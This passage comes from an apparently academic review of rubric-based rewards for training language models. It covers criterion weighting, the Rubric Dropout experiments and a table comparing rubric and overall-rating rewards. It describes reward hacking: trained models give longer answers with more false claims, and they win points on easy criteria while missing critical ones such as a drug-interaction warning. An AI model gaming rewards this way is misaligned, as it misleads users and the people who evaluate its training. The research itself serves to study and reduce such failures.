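The rubrics' contents may explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether a claim is true or that forbid something carried 8.6%. Listing every way an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. After training, answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

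This resembles the neglect that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, although the neglected qualities here had a little weight instead of none. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the rubrics' contents correlational. They ran each set-up only once, and no people judged overall quality. Asking the judges about conciseness may also have drawn their attention to length. A direct test would be to add criteria against errors and padding, retrain the model, and check whether the decline disappears.

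Rubric scores are usually calculated by adding up the points for each criterion, which makes it easier to neglect an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easy ones. If a warning about a dangerous drug interaction is worth 5 points and five minor criteria are worth 1 point each, an answer that meets only the minor criteria scores the same as one that gives only the warning. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

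Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried leaving out criteria at random. They first showed that training on rubric rewards can make response quality rise and then fall, as it can with learned reward models. On difficult medical questions, the score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%, then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. They then dropped a different 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step.

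Randomly dropping half the criteria during training raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Unlike when a criterion is left out permanently, every criterion still has some influence over the course of training, but the system can't rely on the same shortcut being rewarded at every step. Random dropping slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, as science scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak. Since GPT-4o-mini did the checking, much of that decline may reflect its mistakes rather than gaps in the rubrics.

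It is not yet clear whether rubrics are harder to exploit than black-box rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that they are, because a single overall score compresses too much and separate criteria leave fewer loopholes. *RubricArmor* (2026), which tries to repair rubrics before training, treats both kinds of reward as exploitable. Go and colleagues found less overoptimisation with named criteria, but only under best-of-n sampling.

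Rezaei and colleagues make a closer comparison under reinforcement learning, though they use a language model's overall rating instead of a trained reward model. The table gives win rates in percent for general requests.

| Reward used in training | Own test set | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating by a language model | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
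| Rubrics written by a language model | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubrics written by people | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |

Rubrics written by a language model did about as well as its overall rating, so splitting the judgement into criteria brought little benefit by itself. Most of the gain came from having people write the criteria, and the gain was much larger on the researchers' own test set than on public ones. The table covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show whether quality had peaked earlier and begun to fall.

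None of Rezaei, Mahmoud, Yang or their colleagues trained a black-box reward model on the same prompts, so their results can't show which kind of reward fails sooner. The results do show that named criteria can help explain a failure after it happens. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace a likely cause by sorting the criteria and adding up their weights.
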